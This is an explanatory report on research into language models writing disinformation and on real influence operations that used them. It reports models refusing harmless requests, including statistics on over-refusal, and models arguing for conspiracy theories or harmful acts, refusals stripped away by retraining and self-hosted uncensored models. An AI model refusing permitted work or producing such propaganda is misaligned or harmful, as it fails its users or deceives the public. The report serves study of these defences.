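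Sometimes the model wrote the article but added a disclaimer that the content was false or that an AI had written it. ChatGPT did this in 12 of its 120 articles and refused three other requests. Falcon refused 35 and added disclaimers to 11. Raters found no refusals or disclaimers in the 600 articles from the other five models. These numbers could change without notice, since ChatGPT had refused or added a disclaimer 25 times out of 120 in an earlier trial run in March 2023. A disclaimer is weaker protection than a refusal because the false article still exists, and whoever publishes it can leave out the warning.

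GPT-4 rated the three models that were added to the study too late for human rating. By its count, Llama-2 refused 42 of 120 requests and added disclaimers to 24 articles. However, GPT-4 was unreliable at this task. In Falcon's articles it counted 52 disclaimers where people had counted 11, and it missed about half of the refusals.

In a third kind of failure, the model paraphrased the narrative without adding any argument. Such an article gets a high rating for agreement and a low one for new arguments, and a reader would not learn from it why anyone believes in the Pellworth baker. The same behaviour would count as success in the REIT setting, where the task is only to produce rewordings.

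### Articles for particular readers

A prompt can also name an article's intended audience. *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (Zugecova, Macko and colleagues, 2024) reuses six of the 20 narratives and covers seven broad audiences: European conservatives, European liberals, rural people, urban people, students, parents and seniors. Six models wrote articles from prompts that named no audience, only named the group, or both named and described it. The researchers share the resulting 2,268 articles on request for non-commercial research, but they have not published the prompts.

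Three language models scored how well each article suited its audience, from 0 to 3. As a check, five people scored a sample of 109 articles, and their average scores correlated with the models' at 0.76. The models were better at detecting whether an article was tailored at all than at rating how well it was tailored. The people gave identical scores in only a third of cases.

When they didn't refuse, all the models except Falcon, the oldest of the six, mostly produced well-tailored articles, and describing the group improved the tailoring. They did best with political groups, above all conservatives, and worst with students and urban people. This may be because the training data contains much more writing addressed specifically to conservatives than to city dwellers. Zugecova and colleagues didn't test whether the articles persuaded anyone. They acknowledge that tailored text needs the same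 channels to reach readers as any other text, and that other researchers have found only limited effects from targeting messages at small groups.

Most of the articles supported the false narrative. Of the 266 that disagreed with it, all but 20 were refusals. Google's Gemma 2 refused about two thirds of its requests, far more than any other model. Across all six models, refusals fell from roughly one in six requests when the prompt named no audience to one in ten when it described the audience in detail. Zugecova and colleagues urge developers to fix this drop, though they concede that the audience may not be the cause, since the prompts with descriptions were also longer.

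Some texts also contained placeholders, tags or bits of computer code that don't belong in a news article. An automatic check by a language model found these in up to 13% of a model's articles, and in 1 or 2% for the models with the fewest.

All six models are from 2024 or earlier, so the figures apply to that generation. The newer models in the format benchmarks follow instructions about form more closely, but this could make them better at either tailoring an article or refusing to write it, depending on how their developers trained them.

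### Whether detectors recognised the articles

Both research teams ran their articles through detectors of machine-generated text. Vykopal and colleagues combined their 1,200 articles with 73 false articles written by people. The best detector was trained on news articles written by ChatGPT. Given a random machine-written article and a random human-written one, it would rank the machine-written article as more machine-like about 97% of the time. Grover's detector, which had done very well on Grover's own articles in 2019, would be right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

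Ranking texts by how likely they are to be machine-written is easier than classifying them, because classification needs a threshold. Vykopal and colleagues chose the best threshold for each detector using the same articles they tested it on, and they describe the results as a theoretical maximum. Even with this advantage, the best detector had a macro F1 score of 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect and machine and human texts count equally. For several ready-made detectors, the best threshold was close to 0 or 1, so anyone who used them without adjustment would have got worse results. The researchers did not try to disguise the articles, though a determined propagandist might.

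Tailoring articles to an audience made little difference to how often detectors recognised them as machine-generated. Zugecova and colleagues used three detectors, which on average recognised 91% of the articles written for no particular audience and 88% of those written for an audience described in detail. The best detector caught 99.6% in both cases. Their collection contains no human-written articles, however, so these figures don't show how often the detectors would mislabel human writing as machine-generated.

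## Refusal and fine-tuning: stopping the text from being written

To use a language model, a propagandist needs one that can write the text, regular access to it, a way to spread the output, and an audience that the output can influence. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a report by Josh Goldstein and colleagues, groups the possible defences by which of these they remove. Developers and governments can change how companies build models and who may use them. Platforms can limit the spread of the content, and teachers or software can help readers judge it. Only changes to how models are built or who may use them take effect before an article is written.

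### Building models and controlling access

The surest defence is not to build large language models at all, which Goldstein and colleagues considered extremely unlikely even in 2023. One milder option they discuss is training models to be more factual. They expected this to reduce falsehoods in ordinary use but doubted it would stop influence campaigns, most of which build on something true. A model that never stated a falsehood could still write a slanted article, and a skilled user might persuade people better with it than with one that often made false claims.

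Governments could also restrict training data or computer chips. Goldstein and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 0.5% of the world's cloud computing could train a model 200 times larger than the largest at the time, so a regulator might not notice such a project. They add that governments are often the most effective propagandists and are also the best placed to get around hardware controls.

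A developer can control access more easily if it keeps the model on its own servers. It can ask users to state their purpose, admit only trusted institutions, limit the number of outputs or block certain requests. OpenAI originally asked for a purpose but later switched to a faster, more automated sign-up. A limit on outputs would hinder someone who wants thousands of social media posts, but would barely affect someone who wants five background articles about a baker in Pellworth.

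Goldstein and colleagues describe all such restrictions as a collective action problem. Every company has a commercial reason to be less strict than its rivals, and a propagandist needs only one lax provider. Restrictions also achieve little once a freely available model is good enough to write propaganda.

### How developers train refusal

Refusal puts the screening inside the model. Developers generally train it with the methods that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They collect requests that break their rules, pair them with answers that decline, and train the model to imitate those answers or to prefer them to answers that comply. A refusal is text like any other, so training raises its probability after some prompts and should leave it low after the rest. Companies may add separate safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes automated classifiers for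 detecting signs of misuse and a team that investigates coordinated abuse.

The training examples can't cover every falsehood. Nobody at the company has heard of the Pellworth baker, so whether the model refuses to write about him depends largely on how closely the request resembles those it learned to decline. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) found that the form of the request affected refusal far more than the claim did. The test asked four leading models for rhetorical fallacies, such as attacks on an opponent's character, about 80 claims at four levels of controversy, using seven kinds of prompt and collecting 23,990 answers. Refusal rates differed by only 11 percentage points across the claims, but changing the kind of prompt could move a single model's rate by nearly 100 points.

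With one kind of prompt, refusals almost disappeared in all four models. The models then usually named the manipulation they were using in the same answer, but whoever publishes the text can delete that label, just as they can delete a disclaimer.

Judging the claim instead would also cause problems. The prompt doesn't show whether a novelist, a researcher or a propagandist wrote it, and many lawful requests look similar because campaign speeches, charity appeals and opinion columns are deliberately one-sided. Refusing every claim too recent for the model to have learned about would prevent it from helping people write up real news.

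If propagandists are rare, even a fairly accurate model would mostly refuse people who aren't propagandists. Suppose 10,000 people ask for a one-sided article, 100 of them are propagandists, and the model refuses 90% of the propagandists and 5% of everyone else. It would turn away 90 propagandists and 495 other people. Refusing fewer of the other people would require either better evidence of intent, which the prompt seldom contains, or letting more propagandists through.

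### Thirteen models and a British election

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models, released between February 2019 and April 2024, on 2,200 requests for material that a disinformation campaign could use. Half of the requests concerned false voting information, such as a changed election date, and half concerned invented claims about members of the British parliament. The requests were for the first two sentences of a news article, a social media profile, a post about the news or a reply to a post. The study also included 50 harmless questions about elections for comparison.

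GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted the answers into four groups: compliance, refusal, incoherent text, and "soft refusal", in which the tested model avoids the request without openly declining it. In a sample of 100 answers that people had also labelled, it found 98% of the refusals, but 16% of the answers it classified as refusals belonged in other groups.

Across all 13 models, the refusal rate was 12.4% for the half of the requests about politicians and 6.8% for the half about voting information. Only three models (Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro) refused more than 10% of either half. The older models often failed without refusing. The five oldest produced 83.5% of all the soft refusals and incoherent answers, which suggests that some of their apparent caution was an inability to do the task.

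All three refusing models were also much more likely to decline when the prompt asked for a right-wing persona than for a left-wing one. They refused more often to write about women than about men, and about Labour politicians than about Conservatives. Williams and colleagues suggest that this unevenness comes from the data used for pretraining or safety training. A safeguard that protects one party's candidates better than another's is hard to defend during an election, whatever the cause.

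Llama 2 and Gemma also refused some of the harmless questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro didn't, so a model can refuse some malicious requests and still answer ordinary questions about elections. Two models that refused none of the malicious requests declined a harmless question only because they lacked current information.

The researchers made no attempt to get around refusals, so the compliance they found was the models' ordinary behaviour. However, their test was lenient in some respects. Two sentences are much less than a background article, and many of the requests look innocent on their own. One invented claim was that a politician had approved a nuclear power station, which a model has no obvious reason to refuse.

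### Tests of newer models

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, tested whether models would try to persuade someone of a given statement, regardless of success. They used software to generate 600 statements in six categories, including conspiracy theories, and checked the results by hand. A second model played a person whose initial belief in the statement was at most 20 out of 100, and a third judged whether each message tried to persuade. On a sample of messages, the judge agreed with the majority of three human raters 84% of the time.

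Every model argued for harmless facts and opinions. Several leading models also argued for nearly all of the conspiracy theories, while o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Llama model refused some of them. Kowal and colleagues describe the safeguards on persuasion as weaker than those on directly harmful actions. One model tried to persuade the simulated person to commit a plainly harmful act in 59 of 100 cases, but refused every time when asked to help with the act itself.

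The researchers are mostly from FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, and universities. FAR.AI reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that after it disclosed the results to three developers, newer versions of their models attempted much less harmful persuasion. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that the improvement did not last at all three. Two of the developers' latest models almost never argued for plainly harmful acts, but the third complied with almost every request. Changing how much the third model reasoned before answering moved its compliance rate on the harmful topics from about 90% to about 25%, but the same change made no difference to the other two.

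Conspiracy theories are closer to this report's subject than incitement is, and even the two improved models refused to argue for them only 15 to 20% of the time, up from roughly zero. In a five-week course project in January 2026, Begmuratov tested four open-weight models on the 100 conspiracy statements, and they argued for them 85 to 100% of the time. The near-zero rates of arguing for violence show that developers can train this behaviour away. They may have tried less hard with false claims, or found it harder to draw the line. Conspiracy theories are also fairly easy to refuse, because a model's training data probably includes statements that they are false.

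Anthropic's own figures from April 2026 are much better. The company gave its models 300 harmful election requests, including requests for misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. In simulated conversations that followed the steps of an influence campaign, the rates were 94% and 90%, respectively. Anthropic chose both the requests and the standard of appropriateness, and its rules forbid misleading people about voting, so the tests cover falsehoods it had prepared for. The results may not apply to false claims about other subjects.

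Anthropic also tested whether models could run a campaign from start to finish without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task with training and safeguards in place, but without them, Opus 4.7 and the more restricted Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks.

Later models have not improved on every measure. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline answers than Opus 4.8 in a new set of longer election conversations. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but answered single harmful requests badly somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Those harmful requests were of all kinds, not just disinformation.

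The results range from almost complete compliance to almost complete refusal, and the tests differ too much to rank all the models on one scale. But refusal varies between models given the same test and between successive versions from one developer, so a newer model may not refuse what its predecessor refused.

### Training a model to write more neutrally

Julia Jose, Ritik Roongta and Rachel Greenstadt tried to change what a model writes when someone asks for propaganda. For *When Agents Persuade*, they took 1,000 news articles, 553 of which a detector had classed as propaganda, and had a model reduce each to a one-sentence thesis. They then had three other models write articles from such theses, using one prompt for propaganda and another for neutral news. OpenAI's GPT-4, o1 and o3 had refused the propaganda prompt, as had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but another OpenAI model accepted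 it.

The propaganda detector was a small language model that the researchers trained on 844 articles. When the three models were asked for propaganda, it classed 77% of the articles from Llama 3.1, an open-weight Meta model with 8 billion parameters, as propaganda, and 99% of those from each of the other two. It also classed 14.4% of Llama's neutral articles as propaganda, compared with 0% and 24.5% for the other two models. Three people labelled a sample of Llama's articles without seeing the detector's results, and their labels closely matched the detector's.

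A second set of detectors counted persuasion techniques sentence by sentence. All three models used more emotive language, exaggeration and flag-waving (appeals to group loyalty) than human propagandists did. One model used flag-waving three times as often as the human writers and appeals to fear four times as often, but Llama 3.1 used name-calling only about a third as often as they did. The prompt had asked for a passionate and uncompromising article, so these counts partly reflect the request and may not show how a model would write calmer propaganda.

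The simplest defence they tried was a system instruction, text that the operator places before the user's request, telling one of the models to be factual and not to produce propaganda. The detector still classed 99% of the articles requested from that model as propaganda. System instructions may work better on models that have learned to prioritize them. Anthropic, for example, found that its own system instructions improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests.

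Jose and colleagues then tried fine-tuning, further training on a smaller collection of examples. Each example paired a neutral article with a propagandistic one on the same thesis. One was the original news article, and Llama 3.1 had written the other. The training treated the neutral article as the preferred answer to a request for propaganda. The researchers compared three methods of training on these pairs.

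Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model only on the preferred articles, raising the probability of their tokens as pretraining does with ordinary text. SFT leaves out the propaganda, so it gives the model no direct signal about what to avoid.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both articles and a frozen copy of the model from before training. It rewards the model for raising the probability of the preferred article, relative to the frozen copy, more than that of the rejected one. The loss depends only on this difference, so it can fall even if both articles become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. Unlike the procedure behind InstructGPT, DPO needs no separate reward model.

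Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines the two ideas. It keeps the SFT loss and adds a penalty, multiplied by a chosen weight, for making the rejected article too likely compared with the preferred one. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred article and $y_l$ the rejected one, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{1 - p(y \mid x)}$$

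Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The probability $p$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, because the probability of a whole article would be almost zero.

Suppose the model gives a neutral article on the Pellworth baker a probability of 0.2 and a propagandistic one 0.4. The odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67, so their ratio is 0.375. Applying $\sigma$ to the logarithm of a ratio $r$ gives $r/(1+r)$, which is about 0.27, and the penalty is −log 0.27, or about 1.30. If training swaps the two probabilities, the ratio rises to about 2.67 and the penalty falls to about 0.32. The penalty never reaches zero, but it pushes the model less and less as the odds shift further toward the neutral article.

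The researchers tested each version of Llama 3.1 using 250 theses and a propaganda prompt, all of which they had kept out of the fine-tuning.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles it learned from | Output classed as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | None | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | Preferred and rejected | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | Preferred only | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | Preferred and rejected | 10% | 1.8 |

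All three methods greatly reduced propaganda. ORPO did best on both measures, although its lead over SFT in the share of articles classed as propaganda was only about 10 in 250, which could be chance. Its lead in the number of techniques was much clearer. DPO's articles contained slightly fewer techniques than SFT's, but the detector classed twice as many DPO articles as propaganda.

### A calm article can still be false

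The detector measures how an article argues, not whether its claim is true. Many of the theses were ordinary news, such as Bahrain being ready to welcome more workers from the Philippines. A propagandistic article on that subject may exaggerate wildly without arguing for a predetermined false claim. The experiment therefore provides little direct evidence about controlled generation, in which the claim is false by definition.

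The training also taught the model to write a neutral article instead of refusing. If asked for propaganda about the Pellworth baker, the tuned model might write a sober account of his life that dates the teaspoon to 1742. The detector would probably not flag it. For some purposes this account would be better propaganda than the original, since a background article works by looking like ordinary reference material. When Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites in 2019, readers found the new versions more trustworthy than the originals.

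The same detector sorted the articles used for fine-tuning and graded the results, so the model could have learned to avoid only what that detector flags as propaganda. Jose and colleagues partly address this with a blind check, in which one person labelled 49 of 50 ORPO articles as non-propaganda and another labelled all 50 that way. The reduction in propagandistic style therefore seems real. It is less certain that the reduction would hold against a determined user, because the final test used one prompt and nobody tried to get around the training.

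### The cost to honest persuasion

Nobody tested whether the tuned models could still write a charity appeal or a campaign speech. Both normally use emotive language, and campaign speeches normally appeal to shared loyalty. The detectors for individual techniques also wrongly flagged a statement that sugar prices were "languishing" as emotive language, and a message about praying for "our state" after an earthquake as flag-waving. A model trained to avoid everything of this kind might become worse at legitimate writing.

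Some models already refuse many harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless requests designed to look risky. Many of the wrongly refused requests concerned persuasion, political disagreement or other sensitive social subjects. The model that refused most still complied with 11.7% of the harmful requests.

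Across the 21 models, refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation with complying with harmful ones (−0.03). If excessive caution made models safer, those that refused more harmless requests should have complied with fewer harmful ones. The models differ in many other ways, so this does not prove that a developer could make a given model refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones. But it does mean that a high rate of refusing harmless requests is poor evidence that a model will refuse harmful ones.

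Newer models can also refuse more harmless requests than older ones. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) examined false refusals when prompts gave the model a social identity to adopt. These refusals fell almost to zero in later Llama models and also fell in Qwen, but rose in Gemma 2, whose 9-billion-parameter version wrongly refused 13% of requests in one task. Model family affected false refusals more than model size did.

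Restricting access has a different drawback. Goldstein and colleagues warn that it gives more power to a few companies and may shut out people who would benefit from the models. A local newspaper or a small campaign group is less likely than a large institution to get onto a list of trusted users.

### What open weights allow

Studies continue to find that people can get around safeguards, even in models whose developers have worked to prevent it. Wei and colleagues conclude from their 2026 survey that users can still obtain misinformation from protected models. Further training can also remove built-in refusals. When Kowal and colleagues retrained a closed commercial model, its refusal rates on five kinds of plainly harmful topic fell from 9–39% to 2% or less.

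A company that runs a model on its own servers can respond to such misuse by withdrawing the altered version, retraining the original or closing an account. With an open-weight model, the person who downloaded it makes those decisions, and some campaigns run their own models. In *Sword and Shield*, Lim, Shi and colleagues (2025) call the spread of open models without safeguards a persistent challenge, even as providers strengthen their own safeguards.

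The kind of fine-tuning that Jose and colleagues tested is especially easy to avoid. They left Llama's original parameters fixed and trained a small set of additional ones, a common way to save computing power. Anyone who has the additional parameters as a separate file can run the model without them. A developer could build the change into its next model, but that would not affect copies of earlier ones. Someone who downloaded Llama 3.1 in 2024 still has the version that, when asked for propaganda, wrote text that the detector recognised as propaganda 77% of the time.

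## How influence campaigns have used generated articles, and how they were caught

Some influence campaigns run open-weight models on their own machines, and others have used ChatGPT as ordinary customers. Outsiders know much of this because campaigns were careless. Some published the model's notes to its user along with the article, and one had ChatGPT write internal reports that discussed its employees' wages.

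### DC Weekly

In December 2023 the BBC, working with researchers at Clemson University, revealed that DC Weekly, which presented itself as an American news site, belonged to a Russian influence operation. Its journalists were fictional, and its professional look came from a ready-made template. The operation used the site to launder more than a dozen false stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, by giving them a respectable-looking source before other people passed them on. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated the false story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

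The operators crafted these stories carefully and surrounded them with thousands of ordinary news items taken from elsewhere. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied the site's whole output in *Generative propaganda*. They downloaded its posts before the exposure became public and analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, about 94 a day.

Until 20 September 2023, DC Weekly copied its news almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and replaced the original outlet's name with its own. From that date the articles were reworded, so searching for a sentence from one found nothing. Wack and colleagues could still match many articles to an original, because both versions appeared on the same day with the same facts, people, quotations and pictures. The originals now came largely from Fox News and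 Russian state media. One of the first reworded articles included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its opinions were not necessarily those of Fox News. The notice was surely left in by mistake, but a model's description of itself is weak evidence of which model it is.

Some other leaked notes described the article as cynical towards the American government and NATO, or as favouring Republicans over Democrats, in line with the prompt. The operators also had a model score candidate articles for importance, presumably to choose which ones to rewrite. A Fox News report on alleged abuses at the US tax authority scored 75, and the explanation of the score leaked too.

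After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues used the busier part of the earlier period as the baseline, because output had dropped in the two months before the switch and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the effect. They can't rule out that something else in the operation changed at the same time. Output probably rose because the site could use more sources. It had depended on a few partisan outlets that already had the right slant, whereas a model could add the slant to mainstream reports and translate Russian ones. Faster writing is unlikely to explain the increase, since copying an article takes even less effort than having a model rewrite it.

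The range of subjects grew as well, though one of the measures for this is odd. Wack and colleagues used a statistical method that groups words into topics, 28 in this case, and estimates what share $p_i$ of an article belongs to each topic. They then calculated the article's entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$$

An article entirely about one topic has an entropy of 0, and one split evenly between two topics has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The average rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it, and it also rose for every other number of topics tested, from 4 to 48. But this average measures the mix of topics within each article, not the range of topics across the site. A site that published 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score 0 despite covering 28 topics.

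A second, more direct measure used a classifier to score, from 0 to 1, how confidently one could say that an article mentioned a given subject. Between June and October 2023, the average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, for crime from 0.61 to 0.83 and for international news from 0.70 to 0.83, while the score for US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October probably explains some of this, but the scores for guns and crime still rose after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The operators may have wanted more crime stories, or the new sources may have run more of them.

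### Were the rewritten articles less convincing?

Wack and colleagues tested this with a preregistered survey experiment, meaning they filed their plan before collecting the data. They randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and agreed on each article's main thesis. Then they recruited 892 American adults, balanced by age, gender and political affiliation. They excluded eight who finished in under 90 seconds and four who failed an attention check, which left 880. Each participant read material from one period, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the thesis and how credible the website seemed.

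Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The older ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, differed by 0.012 (P = 0.513), or about a twentieth of a point on the original scale. Participants were no less willing to share the newer articles.

So the site was not noticeably less persuasive after it switched to AI. But the older articles were partisan journalism and the newer ones were rewrites of other sources, so the experiment can't show that a model writes as persuasively as a person with the same material. It also tested the site's everyday war coverage, since ten articles drawn at random from thousands were unlikely to include anything like the yacht story.

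The operation continued after the BBC's report. By March 2024 the *New York Times* had found several similar sites posing as news outlets in American cities. Wack and colleagues cite research on a network called CopyCop as evidence that these sites also used AI.

### CopyCop in French

CopyCop consists of websites that look like news outlets. Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation, uses it to spread invented or reworked stories. In 2025, VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, and Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, exposed CopyCop's French sites, some of which impersonated real media such as *Le Monde* and *Ouest-France*. *Propaganda Forensics* examines 2,646 articles from 84 of these sites, published between December 2024 and December 2025. It compares them with 2,385 articles by human journalists on similar subjects, supplied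 by the Ouest-France group, which employs some of the researchers.

The researchers had a language model search the campaign's articles for traces of prompts. It flagged 238 articles, or 9%, on 50 of the 84 sites. Of these, 115 contained comments from the writing model about its task, such as a remark that the original article did not mention President Macron. Another 81, mostly on a single site, contained the model's claims of expertise, usually with over 30 years of experience. The other 42 contained stray English. Nobody checked the flags against human judgement, so the researchers treat the numbers as estimates. The English fragments are the least convincing evidence. One of them, an invitation to subscribe to the latest posts, could be a stock line from the website's software. Such fragments were widely scattered, so they may inflate the count of 50 affected sites.

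The most informative leak is a checklist the model generated of how it had followed ten instructions. Some told it to translate an existing article into French and change the wording but keep the substance. Another removed sources by barring any mention of other media. Most of the rest set a political slant by listing whom to condemn and whom to praise. None of the ten supplied a false claim, and one told the model not to add people the original had not mentioned. The article was a rewritten conspiracy theory, so its falsehoods came from the source text.

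The slant could appear in an article on almost any subject. One article, based on a report about thefts of expensive bicycles, concluded that the French government had worsened an economic crisis by ignoring them.

If the campaign used instructions like these routinely, they should have left marks on the whole collection. The researchers compared several of them with measurements:

| Type of instruction | Measurement | Mainstream press | Campaign |
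|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Articles sharing over half their sentences with another article | 2.5% | 10% |
| Removal of sources | Quotation score | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Political slant | Subjectivity | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Political slant | Objectivity | 0.74 | 0.55 |

The quotation score is the share of an article's sentences that contain a quotation. The objectivity score uses fixed word lists to compare names and other markers of fact with subjective words. It was lower for the campaign in 19 of 20 topics. Neither score measures whether an article is true. The campaign's articles were also more negative in tone and grew more so towards the end, while the tone of the mainstream articles stayed steady.

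The articles' slant fits the instructions better than their quotations or overlap do. An instruction not to mention other media does not require the model to delete a quote from a mayor or a witness, so the quotation score tests that instruction only indirectly. The overlap between articles indicates that the campaign recycled its material, which is not quite what an instruction to change the wording would produce.

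The comparison also has confounds, which the researchers acknowledge. The two collections differ in author (model or human), genre (propaganda or journalism) and number of outlets (84 against 12), and any of these differences could contribute to the gaps. Thin sourcing may be common in propaganda generally. Several of the same researchers had earlier studied 100 annotated articles from a propaganda collection that VIGINUM identified in 2023, and found adequate sources in 35% of them, compared with 80% of mainstream articles. Comparing each campaign article with its own source would better isolate the effect of the instructions.

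### Attribution by rewriting

VIGINUM concluded that the sites had used generative AI but named no model. Insikt Group attributed the articles to self-hosted models from Meta's Llama 3 family, some of them altered to remove refusals. The researchers tested this attribution with RAIDAR, a method based on the assumption that a model asked to rewrite a text makes fewer changes if a model wrote it, because the text already follows patterns that models typically produce.

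They had seven models rewrite articles from both collections, using seven prompts, and measured the similarity between an article $t_1$ and its rewrite $t_2$ as

$$s = 1 - \frac{\text{lev}(t_1, t_2)}{\max(|t_1|, |t_2|)}$$

Here $\text{lev}$ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, and $|t|$ is the length of text $t$ in characters. Turning "stone bridge" into "stone ridge" takes one deletion, and the longer text has 12 characters, so $s = 1 - 1/12 \approx 0.92$.

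If Insikt Group was right, the Llama models should have changed the campaign's articles less than they changed mainstream articles. All three Llama models that the researchers tried did, but so did Mistral and Zephyr, a model built on Mistral, although nobody had suspected the campaign of using either. Mistral showed the largest gap. Google's Gemma changed the campaign's articles more than the mainstream ones, and Alibaba's Qwen showed no significant difference.

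The researchers take this as evidence that Llama 3 was used and as a hint that Mistral models were too. The hint seems weak because Llama and Mistral models may produce similar wording, in which case each would change little when rewriting the other's sentences. The confounds apply here too, since a text with few quotations may be easier or harder to rewrite regardless of who wrote it. After the researchers accounted for other factors, the collection an article came from explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. The method also can't identify a model they didn't include, and adding one takes an average of 95.5 hours of processor time.

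### What a hack added

No one could tell from the articles' text who paid for the sites. In November 2026, hackers published data from devices belonging to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Russia. Hock (2026) examined the data in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation “Storm-1516”*, written for the German investigative newsroom CORRECTIV. CORRECTIV describes Dougan as the architect of Storm-1516. According to Hock, the data confirm that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Russian think tank with government ties, financed his activity. In 2022 and 2023, an associate regularly sent proof of payment for running Dougan's fake websites. Earlier media reports place this associate in Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

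The messages also show people passing on claims by hand. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) reports that in May 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, the associate asked Dougan to share two links on his Telegram channel. The links promoted a long-debunked story, which the unit had been spreading since 2018, about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia. Dougan shared them at once. Storm-1516 also relies on a network of influencers to distribute its stories, and Hock says some of them have significant reach. The European Union sanctioned Dougan and others in 2025, but the campaign still tried to stir up voters before two German state elections in 2026.

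### A think tank and seven journalists

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* disclosed two campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. One was Russian and targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI named it Dark Clark after Mia Clark, the invented leader of a research institute called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The local researchers it recruited wrote most of what it published, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians.

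According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They used it less often to produce fake material, including "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes a recording that circulated during protests in Bolivia, in which a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny the claim.

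The operation's most widely spread story began with operators posing as a Peruvian education authority. In internal reports, they described tricking schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

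OpenAI rated Dark Clark's impact at 5 on a scale from 1 to 6, on which few campaigns score above 2. The rating reflects fact-checks, official denials and political reactions, which show that a story attracted attention but not that people believed it.

The Iranian campaign, Bogus Bylines, came closer to using a model for articles. Its operators invented seven journalists and pitched long pieces, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, to small and medium-sized publications. They used ChatGPT to polish the pieces, write to editors and draft internal reports. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, the earliest from July 2025, and rated the impact at 4. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University who also worked on the DC Weekly study, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish,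 which would have been much harder a few years earlier.

The same operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI concluded that planting stories in established media reached more people than running fake accounts. One outlet that carried the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that figure doesn't show how many people read them, and Johnson notes that the articles often drew little reaction either. *Middle East Monitor*, a site based in Britain, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists. One persona's posts on the American site Daily Kos were a less impressive placement, because they appeared in a section where anyone can post without prior review.

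### Catching users by their accounts

A company that runs a model on its own servers can examine what an account does over time. OpenAI (2025) describes its approach as emphasizing patterns of behaviour over isolated exchanges. This partly solves the problem with refusal, which is that a single prompt seldom reveals a motive. One request to polish an essay on the war with Iran looks innocent, but a series of such requests from one account, under seven different names and followed by a progress report to a client, looks suspicious.

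Dark Clark's internal reports were especially useful because they covered pay, hiring and firing at the Social Research Center. OpenAI inferred from these details that the Russians controlled the center and were not just observing it or working there. The reports still needed checking against outside evidence, because the operators sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. Linvill thinks the operators used AI as a shortcut, as many people do at work, and that this helped get them caught.

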